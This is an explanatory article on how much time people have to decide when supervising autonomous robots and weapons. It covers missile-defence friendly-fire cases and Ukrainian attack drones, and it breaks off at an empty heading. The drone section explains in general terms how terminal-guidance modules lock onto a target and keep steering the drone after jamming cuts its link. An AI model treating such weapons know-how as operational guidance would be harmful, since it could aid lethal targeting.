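# Robot autonomy and decision speed in defence and disaster response

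## Robot autonomy and the time available for a decision

Robot autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a given function, such as steering or choosing a target, without a person's input at that moment. The reason armed forces and rescue agencies most often give for paying for it is that a person would decide too late. By the time someone has looked at the screen, understood it and pressed the button, they argue, the missile has hit or the fire has spread. This is sometimes true, but in other cases the problem is a jammed radio or a shortage of operators, and a faster decision would not help. This section uses a few definitions and some simple arithmetic to work out when a person is too slow to decide, and what follows if they are.

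### Autonomy belongs to a function

Calling a robot autonomous means little without naming the functions it performs by itself. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a chapter on how soldiers work with robots, describes autonomy as a spectrum that runs across the separate functions of moving, sensing, identifying targets and engaging them. A drone may hold its altitude in a gust and follow a route by itself but still need a person to choose what it photographs.

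In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Each measurement applies to only one task, since a person can ignore the same robot for longer in an open field than among rocks and trees.

Three terms describe a person's role in a machine's decisions. With a person *in the loop*, the machine acts only after that person approves each action. With a person *on the loop*, it acts without approval while someone watches and can stop it. *Out of the loop* means that nobody approves its actions or watches over it once it has started. An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, uses the terms this way for weapons, but they also apply to a robot lawnmower. If the mower stops at every flower bed, sends a picture to the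 owner's phone and waits for a yes, the owner is in the loop. If it mows while the owner watches with a stop button, the owner is on the loop. If it mows while the owner sleeps, the owner is out of the loop. Here too the function matters, since an owner who decides when to mow may leave all the steering to the machine.

The stop button is worth something only if the owner can press it before the blade reaches the hedgehog.

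### The time test

*Decision time* is the time between the moment a situation can be detected and the last moment at which acting still helps. Human approval is possible only if

sensing time + link delay + human decision time + action time ≤ decision time

Sensing time is how long the machine's sensors take to register the situation. Link delay is the time needed to send the picture to the operator and the command back. Human decision time runs from the picture appearing on the screen to the operator's command, and action time runs from the command's arrival to its physical effect. The same four times add up for a person on the loop, because a veto has no effect if it arrives too late.

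Engineers often measure sensing and transmission to the operator together as "glass-to-glass" delay, the time from the camera lens to the operator's screen. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, measured it on a remotely driven Kia in Luxembourg City. They held a running clock in front of the car's camera and filmed it beside the operator's monitor. Over 100 readings, the delay averaged 202 milliseconds, with peaks above 300 and a measurement accuracy of about 50. A command and its reply took 47 milliseconds, or roughly 23 each way. The wheels usually responded quickly to steering commands, but the lag could reach 750 milliseconds. The researchers judged the car safe to drive remotely below 20 km/h.

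A more recent test, *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), found similar delays, mostly 150 to 160 milliseconds for the video, plus 2 to 20 for the network. Most of the delay comes from the camera, the video compression and the screen, so a better radio network would reduce it only slightly.

The time a person needs varies far more. A driver who sees an obstacle and brakes needs much less time than an operator who has to understand a situation first. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots that had to push through clutter, and the system waited 15 seconds on average for that person's input. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone fleets, pilots needed about 5 seconds to regain awareness of a drone's situation and about 38 seconds to finish a manual correction. A video delay of a fifth of a second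 hardly matters in tasks that take this long, though it matters a great deal to someone who is steering.

Suppose a box falls onto the road 15 metres ahead of a remotely driven car with the delays from Luxembourg, and the car must begin to turn by the time it is 5 metres away (both distances are invented for the example). The decision time is the time the car needs to cover those 10 metres. The video delay takes 0.2 seconds of it and the steering delay takes another 0.75 seconds in the worst case, including the command's trip over the network, which leaves the rest for the driver.

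| Speed | Decision time | Video and steering delay | Left for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 3.6 s | 0.95 s | 2.65 s |
| 20 km/h | 1.8 s | 0.95 s | 0.85 s |
| 30 km/h | 1.2 s | 0.95 s | 0.25 s |
| 40 km/h | 0.9 s | 0.95 s | nothing |

At 40 km/h no remote driver, however alert, can avoid the box. The car may need automatic steering, but whether a driver is too slow always depends partly on the vehicle. If the wheels responded at once, the same driver would have almost 0.7 seconds to decide, and a camera that showed the box 10 metres earlier would add another 0.9 seconds. Driving at half the speed doubles the decision time without new technology.

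The test suits a single decision. Delay impairs continuous steering sooner, because each correction responds to a picture that is already old. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot by joystick with delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy both first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The participants slowed down to stay on the path, but beyond about 400 milliseconds they stopped adjusting their speed further. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a lane-keeping program replaced the driver in 180 simulated runs, and its driving collapsed between 150 and 225 milliseconds of one-way video delay. This limit is sharper than the human one, but it comes from a single controller and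 may not hold for others.

Much longer delays are tolerable when nothing is about to happen. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) reports that when the delay rose from 0.4 to 2.6 seconds, operators searching for targets with a remote robot took two and a half times as long on average. In planetary exploration this is a nuisance rather than a danger, because a target such as a rock will still be there when the operator finds it.

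### Being faster than an opponent

Unlike a falling box, an enemy tries to act faster than his opponent, so in combat the other side sets much of the time available for a decision. The standard account of this comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who developed it in the 1970s. He described fighting as a repeated cycle of four steps. A pilot observes what is happening, orients himself (makes sense of it using his training and experience), decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Soldiers call it the OODA loop, after the initials. Observing corresponds roughly to sensing time in the test above, and orienting and deciding together correspond roughly to human decision time.

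In his briefing slides, published by Air University as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd advises a force to work at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, to get inside the adversary's decision cycle. Suppose one pilot needs four seconds for a full cycle and the other needs six. By the time the slower pilot acts, his opponent has already changed the situation, so his moves fit it less and less. Forty seconds against sixty would have the same effect, because the absolute times do not matter. Boyd also wanted to stretch out the adversary's time while compressing one's own, by distorting what the adversary can observe. A decoy or a smokescreen can therefore give the same advantage as a faster computer. Chuck Spinney, a close associate of Boyd quoted in Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, warns that a focus on absolute speed "can lead one astray."

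People who cite Boyd in favour of automation tend to omit that warning. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, summarise the usual reading as going through the cycle "more skillfully and rapidly" than the adversary, and the argument for machines relies heavily on "rapidly". According to a separate opinion article in The Cipher Brief on human review at machine speed, the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, and an opponent who removes the person runs orders of magnitude faster.

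The arithmetic is right, but it justifies removing the person from a particular system only if the opponent has actually done the same and the seconds saved decide the outcome. The article limits the claim to a narrow class of decisions and says people should keep making most others, including those in planning and logistics.

White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that automation is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line from prediction to action, which removes the feedback that lets a commander notice a mistake. He points to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs wiped out roughly a trillion dollars in minutes, before anyone could intervene. By Boyd's own logic, if both sides take the person out of the loop, neither gains a speed advantage, and both have less time to catch an error.

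### How many robots one person can run

Operators can also be too slow because they have too much to look after. *Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can supervise without a loss of performance, and the usual formula is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define both quantities in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Neglect time is the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is the expected time a person must spend with the robot to bring it back to its peak. If a robot can go 60 seconds alone and needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can serve three others in the meantime. The robot the operator has just left is the "plus one", which brings the total to four.

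The formula gives an upper limit and assumes that the robots are identical and work independently, so that no robot can do another's job or depends on another's performance. It also leaves out some of the burden on the operator. Olsen and Goodrich point out that people can keep only a limited number of robots in mind, that interaction takes more effort as the number grows, and that some tasks don't need more robots. Slowing a robot down also raises its neglect time, they note, so a high fan-out can simply mean that the robots are slow.

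Crandall and colleagues tested the idea with forty students, who guided simulated robots through mazes while a second task drew their attention away. Robots under joystick control needed almost constant attention. Robots with a list of waypoints still performed at about 40 percent of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, when the alternatives were at or near zero. The advantage was smaller with a real robot in a condemned building, partly because the robot's estimate of its own position was inaccurate.

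In a further experiment, 24 people each ran three robots, and the predictions matched the results well in simple mazes. In complex mazes, teams that relied on simpler controls finished much faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so the robots were no longer independent. The operators took advantage of this by placing one robot in each area and ignoring those with no goal nearby.

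Published figures for fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, vary with the task. In a search-and-rescue exercise in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out rose from 1.66 to 2.30 when the robot could make its own plans. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites earlier work by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit levelled off at about 8 simulated robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on military swarms, cites a range of 8 to 12. Each drone in *FleetScape* needed a pilot about every 263 seconds, which, given the interaction times measured there, implies roughly nine to twelve drones per pilot.

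*Reverse to Advance* (2026) extrapolates from tests of single robots to estimate that ten robots practising handling tasks would keep one operator busy for 8.5 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the task. These are averages, and the paper notes that they do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once. If two robots call at the same time and each needs 42 seconds, as in one of the tasks, the second waits 42 seconds before anyone looks at it. In the time test, that wait counts as human decision time.

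### Four pressures toward autonomy

People who argue for autonomy often group danger, manpower, the number of targets and reaction time together. The article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, for example, treats them as compounding forces that all push the operator further from control. These pressures do compound, but they have different remedies, and a programme that mistakes one for another may buy the wrong thing.

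There is too little time, in the strict sense, when even a rested operator with a working link and only one machine to control cannot respond in time. Defence against incoming missiles is the standard example. Better sensors can give the operator more time to decide, and faster equipment can shorten the other steps. If the whole process still takes too long, the options are to let a machine perform that one function or to accept the loss.

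An operator can lose contact with a robot even when there is plenty of time to decide. Jamming, which is deliberate radio interference, or a few metres of concrete can break the link. Relays and cables can help maintain contact, and the robot can be programmed to turn back if it loses contact. If it has to carry on, it may need only enough autonomy to navigate, or to fly the last stretch to a target that a person has already selected.

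When each operator has too many robots to manage, the obvious remedy is to add operators. Designers can also cut the interaction time per robot by improving the screen or letting the operator send one command to a whole group. More autonomy in routine functions such as route-finding lengthens neglect time without giving the robot any control over weapons.

Remote control can keep people away from danger without handing any decisions to the robot. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for forty-five days in late 2025 while their operators controlled them from safe locations. A shortage of people is harder to solve with remote control, because each robot still occupies an operator. Commanders who are short of soldiers therefore soon want each soldier to run several machines.

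Only the first of these pressures is strictly about speed, but the others can also slow decisions. An operator who moves back to safety may have a slower link to the robot, and an operator with too many robots leaves some of them waiting.

When time is short, operators may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. An operator who takes two seconds to approve a recommendation that would take a minute to verify has met the time limit but has not properly reviewed it. The Cipher Brief's article on human review argues that such rubber-stamping slows the system down without making it safer.

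In *pre-delegation*, a person decides in advance what a machine may do and within what limits. The person can make this judgement at a calmer moment, but must foresee the situation in which the machine will act. White warns that an adversary can deliberately create a situation that nobody foresaw.

Missile defence comes first because the shortage of time is hardest to dispute there. Next are attack drones in Ukraine, which can lose their link to the operator, and the Pentagon's swarms, which have too few operators for the number of machines. Targeting software follows, where the problem is that people may approve targets without checking them. The disaster cases are robots for nuclear accidents and collapsed tunnels, wildfire drones and triage robots. The rules on human judgement that governments have written or are still negotiating in Geneva come last.

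## Missile defence: Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Since about 1980, navies have let machines fire at sea-skimming missiles because crews have so little time to respond. The three American systems discussed most often are Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a single ship at very short range. Aegis connects a warship's radars, computers and longer-range missiles, and can defend a whole group of ships. Patriot is the US Army's missile battery for defending places on land against aircraft and ballistic missiles, which climb high and then fall on their target. All three can fire without a person approving the shot, but a crew can also choose to make that decision.

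### From the horizon to the ship

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so a ship cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The distance is roughly

radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. An antenna 20 metres above the water picks up a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in roughly 90 seconds. A supersonic missile at 850 metres per second needs 33.

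The crew gets only part of this time. The radar must see the object several times before the computer has a reliable track, a person or a system must rule out a friendly aircraft, and the ship's interceptor takes time to reach the missile. The interception must also happen some distance from the ship, because the wreckage keeps flying. Suppose, using figures invented for this example, that the interception has to happen at least 5 km away, the interceptor spends one second in the launcher and then averages 700 metres per second, and the other steps take the times below.

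| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from the horizon to 5 km out | 75 s | 27 s |
| Detection and a reliable track | 5 s | 5 s |
| Automatic identification check | 8 s | 8 s |
| Interceptor launch and flight | 8 s | 8 s |
| Left for a person | 54 s | 6 s |

An officer with 54 seconds can look at the display, ask a colleague and give an order. The drone pilots in *FleetScape* needed about six seconds just to regain awareness of what one drone was doing.

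A careful captain would also want time for a second shot in case the first one misses. If the crew needs three seconds to see the miss, the time left for a person to decide drops to about 39 seconds against the slower missile. Against the faster one, there is no time for a second shot even if the person decides instantly. Attackers also tend to send several missiles together, and four slow ones arriving at once leave a single officer about 13 seconds for each.

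Warning time is short partly because the ship's radar sits low. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres can in principle detect the same low missile from about 235 km, which gives the fleet 13 minutes against the slower missile and more than four and a half against the faster. These figures assume that the aircraft's radar has that range and can distinguish the missile from the waves, and that the data link to the ship works.

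### Phalanx

Phalanx is the last resort against a missile that has got past everything else. Its effective range is about 1.5 km, which the slower missile crosses in five seconds and the faster one in less than two. Nobody can approve individual shots in that time, so once the crew has switched the gun to automatic, the whole sequence runs by itself:

1. A search radar sweeps the area around the ship and passes on anything that is approaching.
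2. The computer checks each object's speed and course, and discards those that are too slow or will miss the ship.
3. A second radar locks on to the most urgent object, and the gun turns to follow it.
4. When the object comes within range, the gun fires 20 mm rounds at up to 75 a second.
5. The radar tracks the bullets as well as the target, and the computer shifts the aim until the two meet.
6. When the target breaks up or turns away, the gun stops and the search starts again.

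Before step 1, an officer decides whether the situation calls for automatic fire. The officer can switch it off again or hold fire when a helicopter is about to land. During the engagement, the crew is on the loop mostly in name. The check in step 2 does not establish who owns the object, because Phalanx cannot send an aircraft an identification request. The crew therefore has to keep friendly aircraft and the gun away from each other.

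### Deciding in advance with Aegis and Patriot

Longer-range weapons meet more kinds of traffic, so their crews need finer control over what the machine may do. Aegis crews get it through *doctrine statements*, rules they enter in advance. A rule might cover any object that flies below 30 metres, moves faster than 250 metres per second, comes from a given direction and doesn't answer an identification query (the numbers are again invented). The crew also chooses whether Aegis fires by itself when an object fits the rule, or prepares the shot and waits for approval. This is a fairly pure form of pre-delegation, since the captain may activate the rule hours before the missile appears.

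Patriot gives its crews a cruder choice between two modes. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the battery fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, complains mainly that the automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none" arrangement, with few points at which operators can influence the computer's reasoning without taking over the whole job.

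A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode had been adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little friendly traffic flies there, and commanders would accept a great deal of risk in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, and the Army instructed crews not to use the automatic mode when it introduced the system in 1984. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to handle each step. According to Hawley, there were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the Army came away with more confidence in the automatic mode than the evidence supported.

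### The 2003 shootdowns

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It counted eight engagements as successes and one as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

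On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew fired on a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

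The Patriot crew had followed their rules, which allowed self-defence against anti-radiation missiles. But the computer's definition of such a missile was based on the many types in use worldwide rather than those Iraq had, and it was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

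A minute is short but satisfies the time test, and the crew's problem was a lack of information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they never saw the wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that a computer was acting alone. The inquiry thought that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, since its flight path was changing. But waiting was risky, because if the symbol had been right, a missile was heading for the radar that the crew depended on.

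The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, of which one was the transponder and five concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, communications and identification procedures.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any battery fired. They left the computers in automatic mode but told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that they could not fire. Hawley describes what happened when radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries wanted to prepare for a shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The computers were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher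 to become available fired. The interceptor activated its own seeker, which detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the interceptor, a judgement Hawley considers hindsight. He doubts that the crew knew they were shooting at an aircraft. The commanders' precaution had put a person back in charge of the launchers but left the firing decision with the computer, so an order that sounded like preparation removed the only thing stopping the computer from firing.

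### Trust and training

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and the Defense Science Board set these against the nine missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low error rate per flight, roughly one in 20,000, but mistakes made up a much larger share of the crews' engagements. American Patriot units fired on eleven occasions, two of them (18 percent) at friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army report on the system's human problems. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a rare mistake makes up a large share of all alarms, so an operator has good reason to doubt each one.

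The Army had trained its Patriot operators to rely on the system's automation. The Board found that crews followed a "largely automatic" protocol and had learned to trust the software, an approach that made sense for heavy missile attacks but not for crowded skies. Hawley describes a unit culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but neither the training nor the crews' procedures accounted for this. The Army's own investigators criticised "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews with so little training.

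The identification equipment was also known to perform poorly. An Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) noted that too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises in the region, and it recommended operating the batteries manually. The Defense Science Board said it was "puzzled" that the deficiency never received enough support to be fixed properly.

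The Board proposed more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees about training but doubts how much supervision people can provide. The Army general who asked for his investigation had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and slow to work out what is happening when it goes wrong. An automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require. He had warned the Army about most of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an officer on the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

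Adding people also carries risks. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. That approval would often have come too late against a ballistic missile, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the order would have done. Hawley still supports near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, in which more missiles arrive than people can handle, but he objects to using it everywhere else. For ordinary operations he wants crews who have practised on hard cases and know when the computer tends to be wrong.

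By 2017 the Army had added checks to the firing process and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But training was not much longer, and in tests of new software Hawley still saw the same kinds of errors as in 2003 whenever events did not follow the script.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes drew the wrong conclusion from correct data, whereas the Patriot crews fifteen years later believed a computer that was wrong. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the captain ordered two missiles fired at it, killing all 290 people on board.

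The first official account described an aircraft diving at high speed outside the civilian air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation contradicted nearly all of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the airliner was at 10,000 feet, climbing and inside the corridor. The Vincennes' computer had recorded this, and the newspaper's *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the investigators concluded the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on altitude, speed and bearing. The missiles hit the airliner 9 miles from the ship, roughly a minute and a half away at its speed of about 360 knots.

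The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* complicates the usual argument for automation drawn from this incident, that the machine was right and frightened people were wrong. The captain asked about the contact by its track number, 4474, and someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of track 4474, but the Aegis computer had merged two ships' records of the airliner under another number and given 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. The display also made mistakes easier. Speed and altitude did not appear on the main screen, so an operator had to call them up on a smaller one, according to an ABC account that the Los Angeles Times relayed before the report came out.

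The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate with a simpler radar, correctly judged the contact to be an airliner. He didn't pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own, so the Vincennes lost a check that needed no new technology.

Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, said that the captain of the Vincennes never received the "clear evidence" he thought he needed that the aircraft was not hostile. In effect, the captain presumed the airliner was hostile unless shown otherwise, and its failure to answer the ship's radio warnings counted against it. The Tornado's silent transponder counted against it in the same way. An automatic rule covering only fast, descending aircraft would have spared Flight 655, but one as broad as Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile might not have.

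### The Red Sea and the Gulf, 2024 to 2026

More than 30 US Navy surface warships saw sustained combat in the campaign against Houthi forces in Yemen, who fired drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea. The campaign also led to a friendly-fire case that resembles both the Patriot incidents and the Vincennes. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile, and it was destroyed after its aviators ejected. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

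The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstruct the night from it. The cruiser's identification system had been failing for weeks, and the crew on duty did not know it was not working. Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions between ships and jets, had been down for about three hours. The carrier group's radar aircraft had radar trouble, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier, and their system showed the two jets as "unknown".

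The errors continued after the launch. One of the first people to suspect a mistake was the carrier group's lawyer, who noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. A slow cruise missile could have flown in from the horizon in a third of that time.

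Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. His decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), which adds that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only human failings: too little joint training, too few challenges to the captain's judgement and poor cohesion in the group. The cruiser had spent just 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. But The War Zone reports that Navy officers told reporters the identification fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. By omitting this, the Fleet Forces summary overstates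 the crew's share of responsibility relative to the system's.

In the published accounts, the captain of the Gettysburg decided to fire, so this is hardly a case of a machine acting alone. The accounts don't specify which mode Aegis was in or whether a doctrine statement had prepared the shot. There also seems to be no public count of how often crews in the Red Sea let Aegis or Phalanx fire automatically, so anyone who cites the campaign as evidence for or against automatic defence is guessing how much of the firing was automatic. The record for 2003 is better but also incomplete. Hawley states that the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode, whereas the British summary on the Tornado records only that the crew launched the missile.

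On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait while Iranian missiles and drones were attacking the country. All six crew members survived. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* reported that US Central Command spoke of apparent friendly fire. Congressional Research Service figures later listed all three as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. Early suspicion fell on Kuwait's Patriot batteries. But Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the first findings said that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had misidentified the jets and fired on them. If that is correct, no automatic mode was involved.

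Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire brought down an American F-16 that crashed into the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026).

### Does missile defence justify autonomy elsewhere?

Missile defence is the obvious precedent for letting other weapons fire on their own. Operators have very little time to respond to a missile attack, and Patriot stopped every ballistic missile it had to stop in 2003. US policy on autonomous weapons also makes an exception for supervised defences against such attacks. But the precedent depends on conditions that most other weapons don't meet.

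The computer has to identify an object by its motion. Hardly anything except an anti-ship missile flies at a warship a few metres above the water at 850 metres per second, so speed, height and course are nearly all the information the computer needs. The Tornado was lost because the computer's definition of a missile had become too loose to exclude a returning aircraft. Even a narrow definition is not quite sufficient, since the F/A-18 was lost because of a track that corresponded to no real object.

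The system also defends a known place, which makes threats easier to identify. An object on course to hit a ship is a threat whatever its owner intended. By contrast, a drone searching a village cannot use a man's speed and course to determine whether he is a soldier.

The missile's arrival time also limits how long a ship's crew has to act, because the missile hits if they do nothing. An attacking force can usually wait, look again or call off the attack, though this often means losing the chance to hit the target. Its shortage of time may be partly its own choice, although it can be real when the target is about to shoot back or disappear.

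Defending a base against small drones falls in between. The drones come towards a known place, but they fly slowly and can look much like birds or friendly drones. If one appears 5 km away at 50 metres per second, the defenders have 100 seconds, which is more than the crew that shot down the Tornado had. If fifty arrive together, a single operator has two seconds for each. Extra operators would allow more time per drone, but they would not help when a gun has two seconds to stop a single missile.

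## Attack drones in Ukraine: acting after the radio link is lost

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine usually has time to decide but often loses the radio link just before the drone hits. Jamming is therefore the main reason Ukrainian and Russian engineers have given these drones some autonomy. Speed is a secondary reason, unlike on a warship, where the crew can run out of time even when all the equipment works. Both sides also keep the link by trailing a glass fibre behind the drone, which would hardly help if pilots were simply too slow.

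### One attack

The usual weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and a camera. The pilot steers by the camera's video. The Cipher Brief reports that the cheapest cost about $400. A single strike takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Besides the pilot, the crew includes an engineer who prepares the explosive, someone who watches the sensors and the jamming, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

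The crew launches the drone from several kilometres away. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who complained that Russian jammers along the front line broke the connection soon after launch. Ukrainian jammers also do this. If the drone gets through, the pilot flies it to the target area and searches for something worth hitting. At this stage, the drone is high enough for its radio signal to clear most hills and buildings.

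A drone can lose its radio link after the pilot has found a truck and the commander has approved the attack. As the drone descends, hills, trees and buildings can come between it and the pilot's antenna, and the truck may also have its own jammer. The video then breaks up, and the pilot can no longer steer. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres.

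At 20 metres per second (a speed invented for this example), the drone needs 15 seconds to cover the last 300 metres. A truck driving at 36 km/h moves 150 metres in that time, so a drone that flies straight will miss it. If wind pushes the drone off course, it may miss even a parked truck. In the time test, the link delay is now infinite, so a pilot with faster reactions would do no better.

Speed matters more when the target moves. The CSIS study mentions signal delays of two to three seconds, roughly ten times the video delay of the remotely driven car in Luxembourg. The truck covers 20 to 30 metres in that time. Delays this long are surprising, since simple analogue video usually arrives in a fraction of a second, and they may occur only on some links.

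### Lock, tracking and steering

Terminal guidance takes over the last stretch. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module with a camera and a small computer that fits where an FPV's front camera normally sits. The CSIS study gives its price as $50 to $100 and describes a demonstration in which the module worked in three steps:

1. **Lock.** The pilot places the truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch. A red square appears around it.
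2. **Tracking.** The software finds the truck again in each new video frame. A neural network keeps redrawing its outline, because the truck changes shape as it turns and grows larger as the drone approaches.
3. **Steering.** A second program controls the drone's flight. When the square drifts away from the point the drone is heading for, the program corrects the course.

All of this happens on board, so the drone can continue without a signal. VGI-9, another widely used module, also has a cruise control for when the drone is jammed on the way to the target. It holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. After the drone locks onto a target, the pilot can still adjust its course slightly to hit a weak spot on a tank, if the radio link still works.

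Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video of one such attack. The drone loses its signal several times. At 56 seconds, the screen shows the system waiting for someone to confirm the target, and by 62 seconds it has locked on.

The pilot must lock on to the target before the drone comes within the jammer's range. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites a Le Monde report that the TFL-1 module guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres. If jamming starts 200 to 300 metres from the target, the pilot has 100 to 300 metres of flight to lock on, or 5 to 15 seconds at the speed assumed above. A camera that can lock on from farther away gives the pilot more time, just as a radar mounted higher gives a ship's crew more time to react.

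### How it fails

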